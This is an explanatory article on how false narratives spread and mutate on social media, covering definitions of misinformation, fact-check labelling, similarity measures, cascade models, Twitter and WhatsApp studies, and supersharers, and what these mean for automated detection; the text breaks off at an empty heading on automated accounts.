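# How false narratives spread and change on social media, and what this means for automated detection

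## What counts as a post, a claim and a narrative, and how truth is labelled

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. As social media users copy it, they also shorten it, reword it, translate it and attach it to new events. Since the 2010s, computer scientists have built systems that look for false stories automatically, to help fact-checkers, platform moderators and researchers who cannot read everything. A system that searches for a fixed text misses a story once its wording has changed, so work on detection draws on research into how stories spread between accounts and how they change along the way. Most of the evidence on how they spread comes from Twitter (now X) and Facebook, and from stories that fact-checkers chose to check.

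The word "misinformation" was in use before social media existed. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, traced it through academic papers and found that in the 1950s it appeared mostly in medicine and public health. Psychologists later used it to describe how leading questions can plant false details in a witness's memory. The current meaning, which centres on people making, reading and sharing false statements online, dates from about 2016. The number of papers with the word in their title, abstract or other metadata rose from 118 in 2011 to 3,380 in 2023.

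### Misinformation, disinformation and rumour

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive others. A story invented to damage a candidate is disinformation when its inventor posts it, but not when someone who believes it reshares it. Under the broad definition of misinformation, both people spread misinformation.

Many academics define misinformation more narrowly. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a broadly accepted definition covers only content that its creators and spreaders do not know to be false. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) also excludes malicious sharing, and credits a 2017 framework by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan with making the terms misinformation and disinformation prominent. It adds a third term, malinformation, which usually means true information shared to cause harm.

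*A survey of expert views on misinformation* asked 150 academics in the winter of 2022–23 how they define misinformation. The most popular definition, chosen by 43%, was "false and misleading information"; another 30% chose the same words plus "spread unintentionally". Qualitative researchers picked the second version more often (41%) than quantitative researchers (25%), probably because it is impractical to determine the motive behind each post in a large dataset. *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study of fact-checks in 95 languages, uses the broader definition because intention is hard to infer.

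The experts also disagreed about which types of content count as misinformation. Most included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience and excluded satire, but 72% of the psychologists included propaganda, compared with 36% of the political scientists. Two studies of the same platform can therefore report very different amounts of misinformation even if both count correctly.

The definition of "disinformation" is no more settled. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *PCoT* (2025), defines it as verifiably false or misleading information that somebody spreads for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. A website that invents cancer cures to earn advertising money would qualify, but *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* reports that academics put falsehoods spread for profit in a separate class. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) objects to the focus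 on content because it can miss manipulation that needs no falsehood, such as a network of fake accounts that makes an ordinary opinion look popular.

*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) defines a rumour as a story that nobody has yet verified at the time of posting, so it may turn out to be true or false. Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, point out that rumours can be valuable when official sources have reasons to keep quiet, for example when an energy company withholds information about pollution. During the 2020 US election, their monitoring project found "misinformation" and "disinformation" cumbersome and sometimes inaccurate for claims that were still unresolved, and by 2022 it had gone back to "rumor".

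### From a post to a narrative

An invented example shows the units that researchers work with. Suppose that a story starts in a town called Easterby.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post | One message by one account | "My cousin works at the water plant. They turned the chlorine off on Tuesday and told NOBODY. Boil your water" |
| Claim | One checkable assertion, which may appear in many posts | The Easterby plant stopped chlorinating the town's water on Tuesday. |
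| Variant | One particular wording or version of a claim | "No chlorine in Easterby's water since Tuesday, share before they delete this" |
| Narrative | A story that links several claims, actors and events into one explanation | The council is ruining the water so that it can sell the plant to the mayor's friends. |

A mutation is a change that produces a new variant. For example, the cousin in the first row is missing from the third. Only the posts exist on the platform, so someone has to write down the claim and decide which posts make it.

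It can be hard to decide whether two wordings make the same claim. A useful test is whether a single fact-check would settle both. Plant records for Tuesday would settle every version in the table, but not "the chlorine has been off for a month", which is better treated as a second claim. The narrative is even harder to define, since it can also draw on true claims (the council may really have met a buyer) and can persist after any one of its claims is refuted.

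### Where truth labels come from

To compare true and false stories, researchers need each story labelled as one or the other. The most trusted labels come from fact-checks, in which fact-checking organisations publish verdicts on claims and give their reasons. Many organisations use a shared format, ClaimReview, which has separate fields for the claim, verdict, author and date, so researchers can collect verdicts in bulk.

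Quelle and colleagues, who collected about 250,000 fact-checks, describe the limits of such a collection. Organisations choose claims according to their missions and funding. They tend to pick high-profile claims that have already gone viral, and they work in some regions far more than in others. The verdict often arrives after the first wave of sharing is over. The preference for viral claims matters most for research on spread, because if fact-checkers pass over falsehoods that nobody shared, falsehoods in the sample will seem to spread more than falsehoods generally do. Predictions, opinions and private anecdotes are mostly missing too, because fact-checkers need claims they can check. Since verdicts often come late, a detector trained on them learns from stories that have already circulated.

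Rating whole news sites takes much less work than checking posts one by one. A research team or rating organisation scores sites for reliability, and every post that links to a low-scoring site then counts as misinformation. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that this method ignores posts without such a link, which include most of what users say to each other in their own words. They also object that it treats everything on an unreliable site as untrue, whereas professional persuaders avoid outright lies. They cite the Allied command's advice in the Second World War to "never tell a lie which can be discovered".

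Results also depend on which categories of site count as fake news. *Tu crois que c'est vrai* (2025) gives an example in which the ratio of engagement with fake news to engagement with traditional media fell from a quarter to a ninth when "hyper-partisan" and "sensationalist" sites were excluded, leaving only "deceptive" and "conspiracy" sites.

Crowd ratings come from many ordinary users instead of an expert. A study may average the judgments of lay readers. In Community Notes on X, volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Of the 150 experts in the survey, 66% favoured using crowds to detect misinformation. Crowds can look at far more posts than professionals can, but their ratings depend on what volunteers notice and can agree on. Few volunteers will ring the Easterby plant and ask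 for its chlorine records, and a claim that splits the raters along party lines may never get a visible note.

All of these labels fit partly true stories poorly. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), on cancer misinformation on Reddit, cites earlier findings that misleading posts often mix factual and false claims. A message can mislead even when every statement in it is accurate. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. The mechanisms it lists include fabrication, putting real material in the wrong context, leaving out relevant facts and attributing words to the wrong person.

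Suppose the Easterby plant did switch off one chlorine pump for an hour on Tuesday while a second one ran. The post "They switched off a chlorine pump on Tuesday" would be true, but it would still mislead readers who boiled their water because of it. A fact-checker can label it "missing context", but a researcher who uses only the labels true and false must choose one or discard the post. Discarding such posts leaves a dataset with fewer ambiguous cases than a real feed.

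### Measuring whether two texts mean the same

Labels attach to claims, and posts rarely repeat a claim word for word. To recognise the same claim in other words, most current systems turn each text into an embedding: a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model produces in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It compares the directions in which two lists point and ignores their lengths:

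cosine similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Here A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose three texts are represented by invented lists of only three numbers each. "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby" is A = (3, 4, 0), "No chlorine in Easterby's water" is B = (8, 6, 0), and "Easterby council raises water bills" is C = (0, 3, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers in A and B and adding the results gives 3×8 + 4×6 + 0×0 = 48. The lengths of A and B are 5 and 10, so their similarity is 48/(5×10) = 0.96. For A and C the sum is 12 and both lengths are 5, so their similarity is 12/(5×5) = 0.48. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little to do with each other.

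Someone still has to choose the similarity score above which two texts count as the same. Quelle and colleagues deleted a fact-check as a near-duplicate when its similarity to another from the same publisher exceeded 0.95. Texts that disagree can also score highly. "The plant denies turning the chlorine off" shares its subject and most of its words with A, and its embedding will probably be close to A's. A system that relies on similarity alone can therefore confuse a rumour with its correction.

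Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct. Suppose 1,000 posts mention Easterby's water and 50 of them make the chlorine claim. If a system flags 40 posts, 30 of which make the claim, its precision is 30/40, or 75%.

Recall is the share of the relevant posts that the system finds, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Lowering the similarity threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so neither figure is informative without the other. For example, a system that flagged all 1,000 posts would have 100% recall but 5% precision.

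### The analysts

Which error is worse depends on who receives the flags. An analyst is anyone who decides what to do about suspect content, whether a fact-checker, a moderator or a researcher. A fact-checker first chooses which posts to check from those that come in through platform feeds, readers and tiplines, which are WhatsApp numbers that people can message with doubtful content. Many of the posts are trivial or impossible to check. For the rest, the fact-checker searches for an earlier verdict, tries to find where the claim began, contacts the people concerned, writes up the findings and watches for the next version. A platform moderator makes quicker decisions and more of them, applying the platform's rules to each post.

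Larger projects split the work. In the Election Integrity Partnership, which Spiro and Starbird's group worked on, dozens of students searched platforms in parallel. According to *Rumors Have Rules*, they passed what they found to trained researchers for analysis, and to authorities and communicators who might respond.

There are few fact-checkers, and they are unevenly spread across languages. Of the 181 verified organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network that Quelle and colleagues counted in 2023, 86 worked in English, followed by 11 in Spanish and 10 in French. For a small team, a false alarm takes time away from real cases, and a missed variant may go unanswered for days.

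### What data researchers can still obtain

Studies of spread need posts, reshares and their times, and these are now harder to get for researchers outside the platforms. In 2023 Twitter (now X) withdrew its free research API, a channel through which programs can request data. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow public posts on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X's pay-per-use plan charges half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile, and it limits customers to 3 million posts a month. Reading that many would cost $15,000 a month at the listed price, and anyone who needs more must use an enterprise plan.

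The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal right of access. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers public data, such as politicians' posts. Researchers can also apply through national regulators for non-public data, such as records of what users saw. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling find that platforms have been reluctant to share public data, though they are approving a larger share of applications. TikTok's approval rate rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rose from 33% to 61%. In a small, unrepresentative set of self-reports, applicants to X waited 69 days on average for a decision.

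In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part over researchers' access to data. X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to drop contract terms that forbid them to collect it automatically from web pages. It has six months from July 2026 to do so (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The application process for non-public data had barely begun by 19 May 2026, when regulators were still assessing the 49 applications they had received (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

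In Britain, changes to social media data access are at the proposal stage. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes three proposals: clearer legal guidance on scraping, standard ways for users to donate their own data, and an independent statutory body to manage access.

Each route limits what a new study can show. Scraping reaches only public pages. Data donors volunteer, so they may differ from other users. The European right to non-public data covers only "systemic risks" to the Union, and Klinger and colleagues warn that it will not help researchers study an election campaign in the United States or a protest movement in Asia. Yet 95% of the surveyed experts wanted more data from outside the United States, and 85% wanted research to move beyond Twitter and Facebook to TikTok, WhatsApp and others. Much of the best-known work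 on how stories spread used Twitter data from the years of free access, and a team repeating it on X today would have to pay for the data or apply for access.

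## How a false story passes from account to account

The reshares of a post form a tree, which researchers call a cascade. The original post is the root, and each reshare branches off from the post that the resharer saw. Suppose that three followers reshare the cousin's post about the chlorine in Easterby, and that two more people then reshare it from one of them. Researchers would describe this cascade by its:

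- size, the number of accounts that take part (six)
- depth, the longest chain of reshares from the original post (two)
- breadth, the largest number of accounts at any one depth (three)
- speed, the time it takes to reach a given size or depth

Cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. A celebrity's post may get 99 direct reshares, while a rumour may pass along a chain of 100 people. Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, called these patterns broadcast and viral spread. They distinguished them by structural virality, the average number of steps between pairs of accounts in the cascade. It is 1.98 for the celebrity's post and 33.67 for the chain.

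A cascade's size is easier to measure than its depth, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet and not to the retweet that the user actually saw. Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020) point out in *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* that this makes most cascades look like broadcasts. Researchers have to infer the missing steps. *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, for example, uses a rule from Goel and colleagues that orders the copies of a tweet by time and assigns each retweet one likely parent among the accounts in the network. Reported depths and shapes therefore depend partly on the rule researchers use.

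### Growth as a branching process

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which every share causes R further shares on average. R is the infectiousness of the story. One original post leads to an average of R direct reshares, then R × R at the next step, and so on. If R is below 1, the mean size of the whole cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| Infectiousness R | Mean size, counting the original post | Mean number of shares at depth 10 |
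|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.9 | 0.0004 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.60 |

Raising the average number of new shares that each share causes from 0.90 to 0.95, an increase of about 6%, doubles the mean size of a cascade. A slight difference in people's willingness to pass a story on can therefore make a large difference to its reach. When the average is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may keep growing until few new people are left to reach.

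These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely. If reshares happen independently and at random, 41% of posts with R = 0.90 get no reshares at all, and a few very large cascades raise the mean cascade size to 10.

In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2021), Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues tested the model on 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010 and 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage. They estimated R at each depth by dividing the number of retweets by the number one step earlier. The estimate stayed roughly constant over the depths with enough data, at about 0.90 for the links and 0.46 for the referendum. Both collections leave out tweets that nobody retweeted, and the sampling favoured popular links, so typical links probably spread less than these did.

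How well a cascade model fits depends on how it represents users. In the independent cascade model, the common choice, every follower who receives a post has the same chance of resharing it. Gleeson and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that this chance falls as a user follows more accounts, because someone who follows 2,000 accounts will miss most of their posts. Stories on Digg, a site where users voted for news, also departed from the independent cascade model, which severely limited the size of cascades there, according to *Social Contagion* (2012).

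The model also cannot predict when a story will return. Stories often come back after fading, because a news event, a prominent account or an edited copy starts new cascades, which a single R fitted to one cascade cannot predict. When R is below 1, each generation of reshares is smaller on average than the one before, so in the model a story fades and does not come back. Gleeson and colleagues kept only cascades that began in the first half of each collection period, which left out the surge around referendum day. Their good fit therefore applies to ordinary days, but an analyst may care most about the surge.

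### True and false stories on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known comparison of true and false stories. It covers stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, with verdicts that agreed 95–98% of the time. The researchers searched Twitter from 2006 to 2017 for English replies that linked to one of the organisations' sites, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and gathered that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times.

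False stories did better on every measure:

- True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.
- True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.
- No true cascade went deeper than 10 steps, while some false ones reached 19.
- Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after adjustment for the original account's age, activity, followers, followees and verification.

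The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average, tweeted less and were newer to Twitter, so they do not explain the gap. Bots (automated accounts) do not explain it either. When Vosoughi and colleagues removed accounts flagged by a bot detector, false stories still spread further, and adding the bots back sped up true and false stories about equally.

Fact-checkers' preference for viral claims could have inflated the result. To test this, three students checked a separate sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False stories again spread further, faster and deeper. This is good evidence that fact-checkers' choices don't fully explain the result, but the students' sample came from a computer program that looks for rumours. Both samples therefore compare false stories with true stories that somebody had reason to doubt, and mostly leave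 out ordinary news.

The results also depend on whether one counts cascades or stories. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021), which reused the data, reports that the 126,301 cascades belong to only 2,448 rumours, or about 50 each. If 5,000 people post a true story independently and nobody retweets them, the story counts as 5,000 cascades of size one, which makes true stories look less contagious. Something like this happened, since Vosoughi and colleagues found that a larger fraction of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades.

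An earlier Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Across about 4,000 rumours, true ones got more shares per rumour than false ones, with little difference in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues give this result less weight because the sample was smaller and mostly predates the rise of false news after 2013. They add, correctly, that more shares per rumour need not mean deeper or faster spread. But shares per rumour is arguably the better measure of how many people passed a falsehood on.

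### What remains after matching on size

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they are larger. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) therefore drew samples from Vosoughi and colleagues' data in which the true and false cascades had identical sizes. The structural differences almost vanished in these samples.

The method can find differences where they exist. When Juul and Ugander also matched Twitter cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, the differences in shape persisted.

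Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, slides from a talk on this work, explains why size can account for so much. In simple models, R affects how likely a cascade is to reach a given size, but not its shape once it has that size. Cascades of three posts are enough to see this. Either two people reshare the original (a fork), or one person reshares it and another reshares from that person (a chain). Suppose that the number of reshares of each post follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, with mean R. Then

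probability of a chain = e^(−3R) × R²

probability of a fork = e^(−3R) × R² / 2

R enters both expressions in the same way, so dividing one by the other cancels it. Two-thirds of three-post cascades are chains, whether R is 0.5 or 0.95, and R cancels in the same way at every size. A more infectious story produces more large cascades, but its cascades of 1,000 posts have the same mix of shapes as those of a less infectious story.

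False stories in these data spread further and deeper, probably because people reshared them at a higher rate. True and false cascades of the same size have about the same structural virality. This weakens the argument of Vosoughi and colleagues, who took the higher structural virality of false cascades as a sign that falsehood relies more on person-to-person spread than truth does. Speed is less settled. Juul's slides list it among the properties that should grow with cascade size, but with a question mark.

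Ugander told Stanford News, in *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, that platforms would slow true and false stories equally if they demoted accounts with many followers or warned users about stories that have passed through long chains. He would rather make false stories less infectious, for instance by prompting people to think about accuracy before they share.

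WhatsApp lets users forward a message to at most five groups, and to only one group once it has been forwarded many times. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella asked whether misinformation spreads differently there in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2026). About 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated messages from 5,953 groups, and a professional fact-checker labelled 2,019 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". The researchers could see only when a message appeared in a group, so they inferred its path between groups from those times. They then fitted a tree in which every group passes the message to b others over h steps.

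Liu and colleagues conclude that misinformation spreads more broadly and deeply than other viral messages. The average branching factor b was 3.68 for misinformation and 3.47 for the other messages, and the average height h was 4.86 and 4.77. In their model, however, b and h together determine a cascade's size. A tree with the averages for misinformation would cover about 770 groups, compared with about 530 for the other messages. Their regression controls for how often people had forwarded a message but not for cascade size, so the finding could be another case of false stories simply having larger cascades.

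### Why people might reshare false stories more

The higher rate of resharing is therefore what needs explaining. A proposed cause could explain it in two ways. False stories may have more of some feature that makes people share, or that feature may have a stronger effect when the story is false. Many of the experiments below show only that a feature increases sharing in general.

Vosoughi and colleagues proposed novelty as a reason that people share false rumours. For about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours, they sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting. A topic model, which sorts texts by the words that occur together, described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. False rumours differed more than true ones from what the users had recently seen, and replies to false rumours expressed more surprise. They do not claim that novelty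 caused the retweets. The test also covered only users who had retweeted rumours, so it cannot show which equally novel tweets they ignored.

Replies to false rumours contained more words of fear, disgust and surprise than replies to true ones, but this does not show that these emotions drive the spread. Pröllochs and colleagues found that larger cascades of false rumours went with words of anger, anticipation and trust, while surprise, fear and disgust had smaller effects in the opposite direction. False rumours were more negative than true ones overall, yet those with wording one standard deviation more positive reached 61% more users.

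These findings are correlations. Pröllochs and colleagues took the emotional words from replies, which accumulate as a cascade grows, so the spread may have produced some of that wording.

The most thorough evidence concerns moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1.06 million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and labelled each by the quality of the linked site. Links to low-quality sites drew more "angry" reactions on Facebook. On Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were 1.4 to 2.7 times as high for such links, depending on the dataset. In one pair of datasets, the same users had posted both kinds of link, so differences in audience are less likely to explain the result. Posts that provoked more outrage also got more shares.

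McLoughlin and colleagues then tested whether outrage causes sharing by showing 730 Americans 20 fact-checked headlines, half of them chosen to provoke more outrage than the other half. Participants said they were more likely to share the more outrageous headlines, by about the same amount whether the headlines were true or false. So outrage can help explain the gap only because misinformation provokes more of it. In a companion experiment with 745 people, outrage had no clear effect on how well participants told true headlines from false ones.

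Another explanation is that people care about accuracy but do not think about it while they scroll. *(Mis)perception of bias in print media* summarises the main experimental finding, which is that people who spread misinformation focus on other things, such as whether a story suits their politics, and become less willing to share false news after a prompt to consider whether it is true. Ugander cites the same research when he recommends accuracy prompts. If inattention is the main cause, prompts should work well, since people need only apply a standard they already hold.

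McLoughlin and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause for outrageous stories. People may share such a story to show which side they are on, and if someone corrects them, they can say that it would be "outrageous if true". On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also got more shares from people who had not opened them. Research on partisanship also supports this view. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, cites a recent analysis in which a model based on partisan motives explained the sharing of misinformation better than any other model.

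Even people who often think about accuracy pass on doubtful stories. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter and found that 24% were willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they shared items they were unsure of, about 37% said the item seemed interesting and 38% said they wanted a second opinion, though sharing for that reason still adds to the cascade.

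Habit is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it here is weak. McLoughlin and colleagues list habitual responses to familiar content among the motives unrelated to accuracy. People might share a link without opening it out of habit or to make a political point, and the study's data cannot separate the two. The researchers found a similar pattern for every emotional reaction on Facebook, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to outrage.

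Repetition makes statements seem truer, an effect psychologists call illusory truth. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether repetition also makes people more likely to share statements. In their first experiment, 160 participants read 30 health statements. Later they rated 60 statements, half of them repeats, from 1 to 100 for how much they wanted to share each one and, separately, for how true it seemed.

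| Average willingness to share | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| False statements | 25.8 | 27.8 |

One earlier exposure raised willingness to share by about two points for both true and false statements, and the increase in perceived accuracy accounted for the effect. A second experiment, with 100 people and general-knowledge statements, found the same pattern. Repetition therefore cannot explain why false stories do better than true ones, unless people see false stories more often. The repetition effect also seems to conflict with novelty as an explanation. Both could be right if people like topics that are new in their feed but trust a particular statement more once they have seen it, though none of these studies tests that.

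Vellani and colleagues' participants were about twice as willing to share true statements as false ones, and McLoughlin and colleagues' participants were about equally willing to share either, so neither experiment reproduces the advantage of falsehood on Twitter. This may be partly because the experimenters chose the statements, whereas the false stories on Twitter are those that someone thought worth inventing or passing on. Another reason may be that people predict their own behaviour badly. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, showed people a false article about vaccines; 52.1% said they would share it on Facebook, but 13.8% did so when they had the chance straight afterwards.

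False stories may also spread further because they take longer to resolve. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, worked with journalists to label 330 Twitter conversations about rumours from nine news events, including the 2014 Sydney siege. True rumours tended to be resolved sooner than false ones, and until a rumour was resolved, users tended to support it whether it was true or false. A false rumour could therefore collect more shares just by staying unresolved longer, even if users had no preference for false stories. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, false cascades lasted 150 hours on average and true ones 72. This fits the explanation, but false cascades could also last longer because they are larger for some other reason.

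### Detecting false stories from the shape of their cascades

If false stories spread in a recognisable pattern, a detector could find them without analysing their text, so it would work in any language and even when a story was reworded. Pierri and colleagues built such a detector using Twitter data from early 2019. They compared 5,775 articles from sites known for misleading content with 6,978 from mainstream outlets. For each article, they drew a network of the accounts that had retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to one another about it. They then gave simple classifiers seven measures of that network, such as the size of its largest connected part and how tightly its users clustered.

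They report an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen misleading article above a randomly chosen mainstream one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They also sorted the networks into three size bands and trained a classifier on each. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

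| Accounts in the network | Number of networks | F1 score (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 6,817 | 0.65 |
| 100 to 999 | 5,505 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 or more | 431 | 0.85 |

The accuracy holds up under this rough matching on size, and in the large networks it is higher than the 0.71 for all networks together. The apparent conflict with Juul and Ugander, who found almost no difference in shape at equal size, may arise because a band from 100 to 999 accounts still allows a tenfold difference in size, and several of the seven measures are closely related to size.

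The labels probably matter more. Juul and Ugander used verdicts on individual stories, while Pierri and colleagues labelled every article by its site and counted satire as misleading. They also combined all of an article's cascades, replies and mentions into one network. A detector trained on this data may have learned how the regular readers of certain sites talk to one another, which is useful for finding those sites' articles but little help in judging whether a given claim is true.

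Some of Pierri and colleagues' checks address this concern. Their classifiers still worked when they left out the two most prolific misleading sites, and when they trained on sites of one political leaning and tested on all sites. They did not test factual articles from small outlets outside the mainstream, which the classifiers might well confuse with misleading ones. A stricter test would pair true and false stories that were shared by the same number of accounts, label each story by its own fact-check, and measure the remaining accuracy. Juul and Ugander's evidence suggests this accuracy would be low for a detector that uses only the shape of the retweet tree.

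*Contrasting Misinformation and Real-Information Dissemination Network Structures on Social Media* compared retweet networks of true and false tweets about the Zika virus in 2016. The two groups differed significantly on every measure, but the networks within each group also varied widely. The network of a typical false tweet can therefore resemble those of many true tweets, so significant differences between the groups do not guarantee a good detector.

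Newer systems use far more information from the network, but they start from cascades that are already large. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* (Ma, Qu and Wang, 2026) follows the groups of users who spread a story from hour to hour. The paper cites Juul and Ugander as evidence that cascades of similar size can differ in structure, but this holds for petitions and videos and hardly at all for true and false news. The evaluation uses 90 cascades, all fake or unreliable, each with at least 100 users and five time intervals. It measures how well the system tracks groups of users, and does not show that the system can tell false stories from true ones.

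Perhaps the more serious limit is how much of a story's spread a detector must see. Pierri and colleagues excluded articles with fewer than 50 tweets and tracked the rest for at least a week. Their detector scored best on networks with 1,000 or more accounts, which were about 3% of the total, and worst on the size range that included over half of the networks.

The branching model suggests that better software would not remove this limit. If true stories have R = 0.90 and false ones R = 0.95, with Poisson reshares as before, a false story is only 1.4 times as likely as a true one to end up with exactly 100 posts, which is weak evidence. At 1,000 posts the ratio is about 55, but by then 1,000 accounts have posted the story. The shape of the tree adds no evidence in this model, because true and false stories of the same size have the same distribution of shapes.

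Real cascades are messier, and a detector could also use who is sharing and how fast. Juul's slides list as an open question whether one can tell two kinds of cascade apart while both are still growing. Pröllochs and colleagues suggest looking at emotional wording in the early stages, when the cascade has hardly any shape to measure.

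## Which accounts do most of the spreading, and what exposure changes

While a cascade is small, its shape is weak evidence of whether the story is false. The accounts in it can be more useful, because a very small number of people share most of the links to unreliable sites.

### How uneven sharing and exposure are

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) followed 16,442 US voters whose Twitter accounts were matched to voter records. It defined fake news sites as those that look like news outlets but lack editorial checks on accuracy. Between August and early December 2016, 0.1% of the panel shared 79.8% of the links to such sites. That is about 16 people, too few for the study to establish much about who they are.

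*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed a larger panel of 664,391 voters around the 2020 election, which included enough heavy sharers to study. In this panel, 2,107 people (0.3%) shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. Some of this concentration is ordinary, since 11,199 people (1.7%) shared 80% of the other political news. By this measure, fake news was about five times as concentrated.

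The "supersharers" of fake news were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average panel member, and were more often women and Republicans. Each posted about 16 links to political news a day, 2.8 of them to fake news sites. About 5.2% of the voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied roughly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

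Baribi-Bartov and colleagues matched voters to Twitter accounts by full name and location, and kept only names that were unique in their area. This excludes foreign accounts, most bots and people who post under a pseudonym, so the 0.3% applies only to voters who post under their own names.

Concentration of exposure is harder to measure from outside a platform. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of their panel received 80% of the fake news links, but they counted every tweet from the accounts a person followed, whether or not the person saw it. The median member of that 1% could have seen almost 4,700 political links a day, more than anyone reads, so the 80% figure probably overstates how concentrated actual viewing was.

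Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues worked with Meta, which can count the posts people view, on a study published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. It covered 231 million US Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by a misinformation researcher in Sydney. The study classed a source as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade magazine report, gives the shares of users who account for most of this exposure.

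| Platform and election | What the researchers counted | Share of people who account for 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2016 | Links shared to fake news sites | 0.1% |
| Twitter, 2020 | Links shared to fake news sites | 0.3% |
| Twitter, 2020 | Links shared to other political news | 1.7% |
| Twitter, 2016 | Fake news links from followed accounts | 1% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Views of posts from untrustworthy sources | 11% |
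| Facebook, 2020 | Views of posts from untrustworthy sources | 23% |

Sharing is far more concentrated than viewing. On Facebook, 23% of users is 53 million accounts, which is too many to call a fringe.

*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found the same pattern outside the United States, in the 2017 French presidential election. Accounts that belonged to no political community sent 43% of all tweets but only 19% of the fake news links. The communities around two candidates, François Fillon and Marine Le Pen, sent 73% of those links.

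Grinberg and colleagues also measured how often people shared a link once it had reached them. When a source suited their politics, people outside the heaviest 1% shared fake and other news at about the same rate. This seems to contradict Vosoughi and colleagues, who found that users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. The gap could arise because Grinberg and colleagues labelled sites rather than individual stories, or because they set aside the accounts that shared most.

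### Automated accounts

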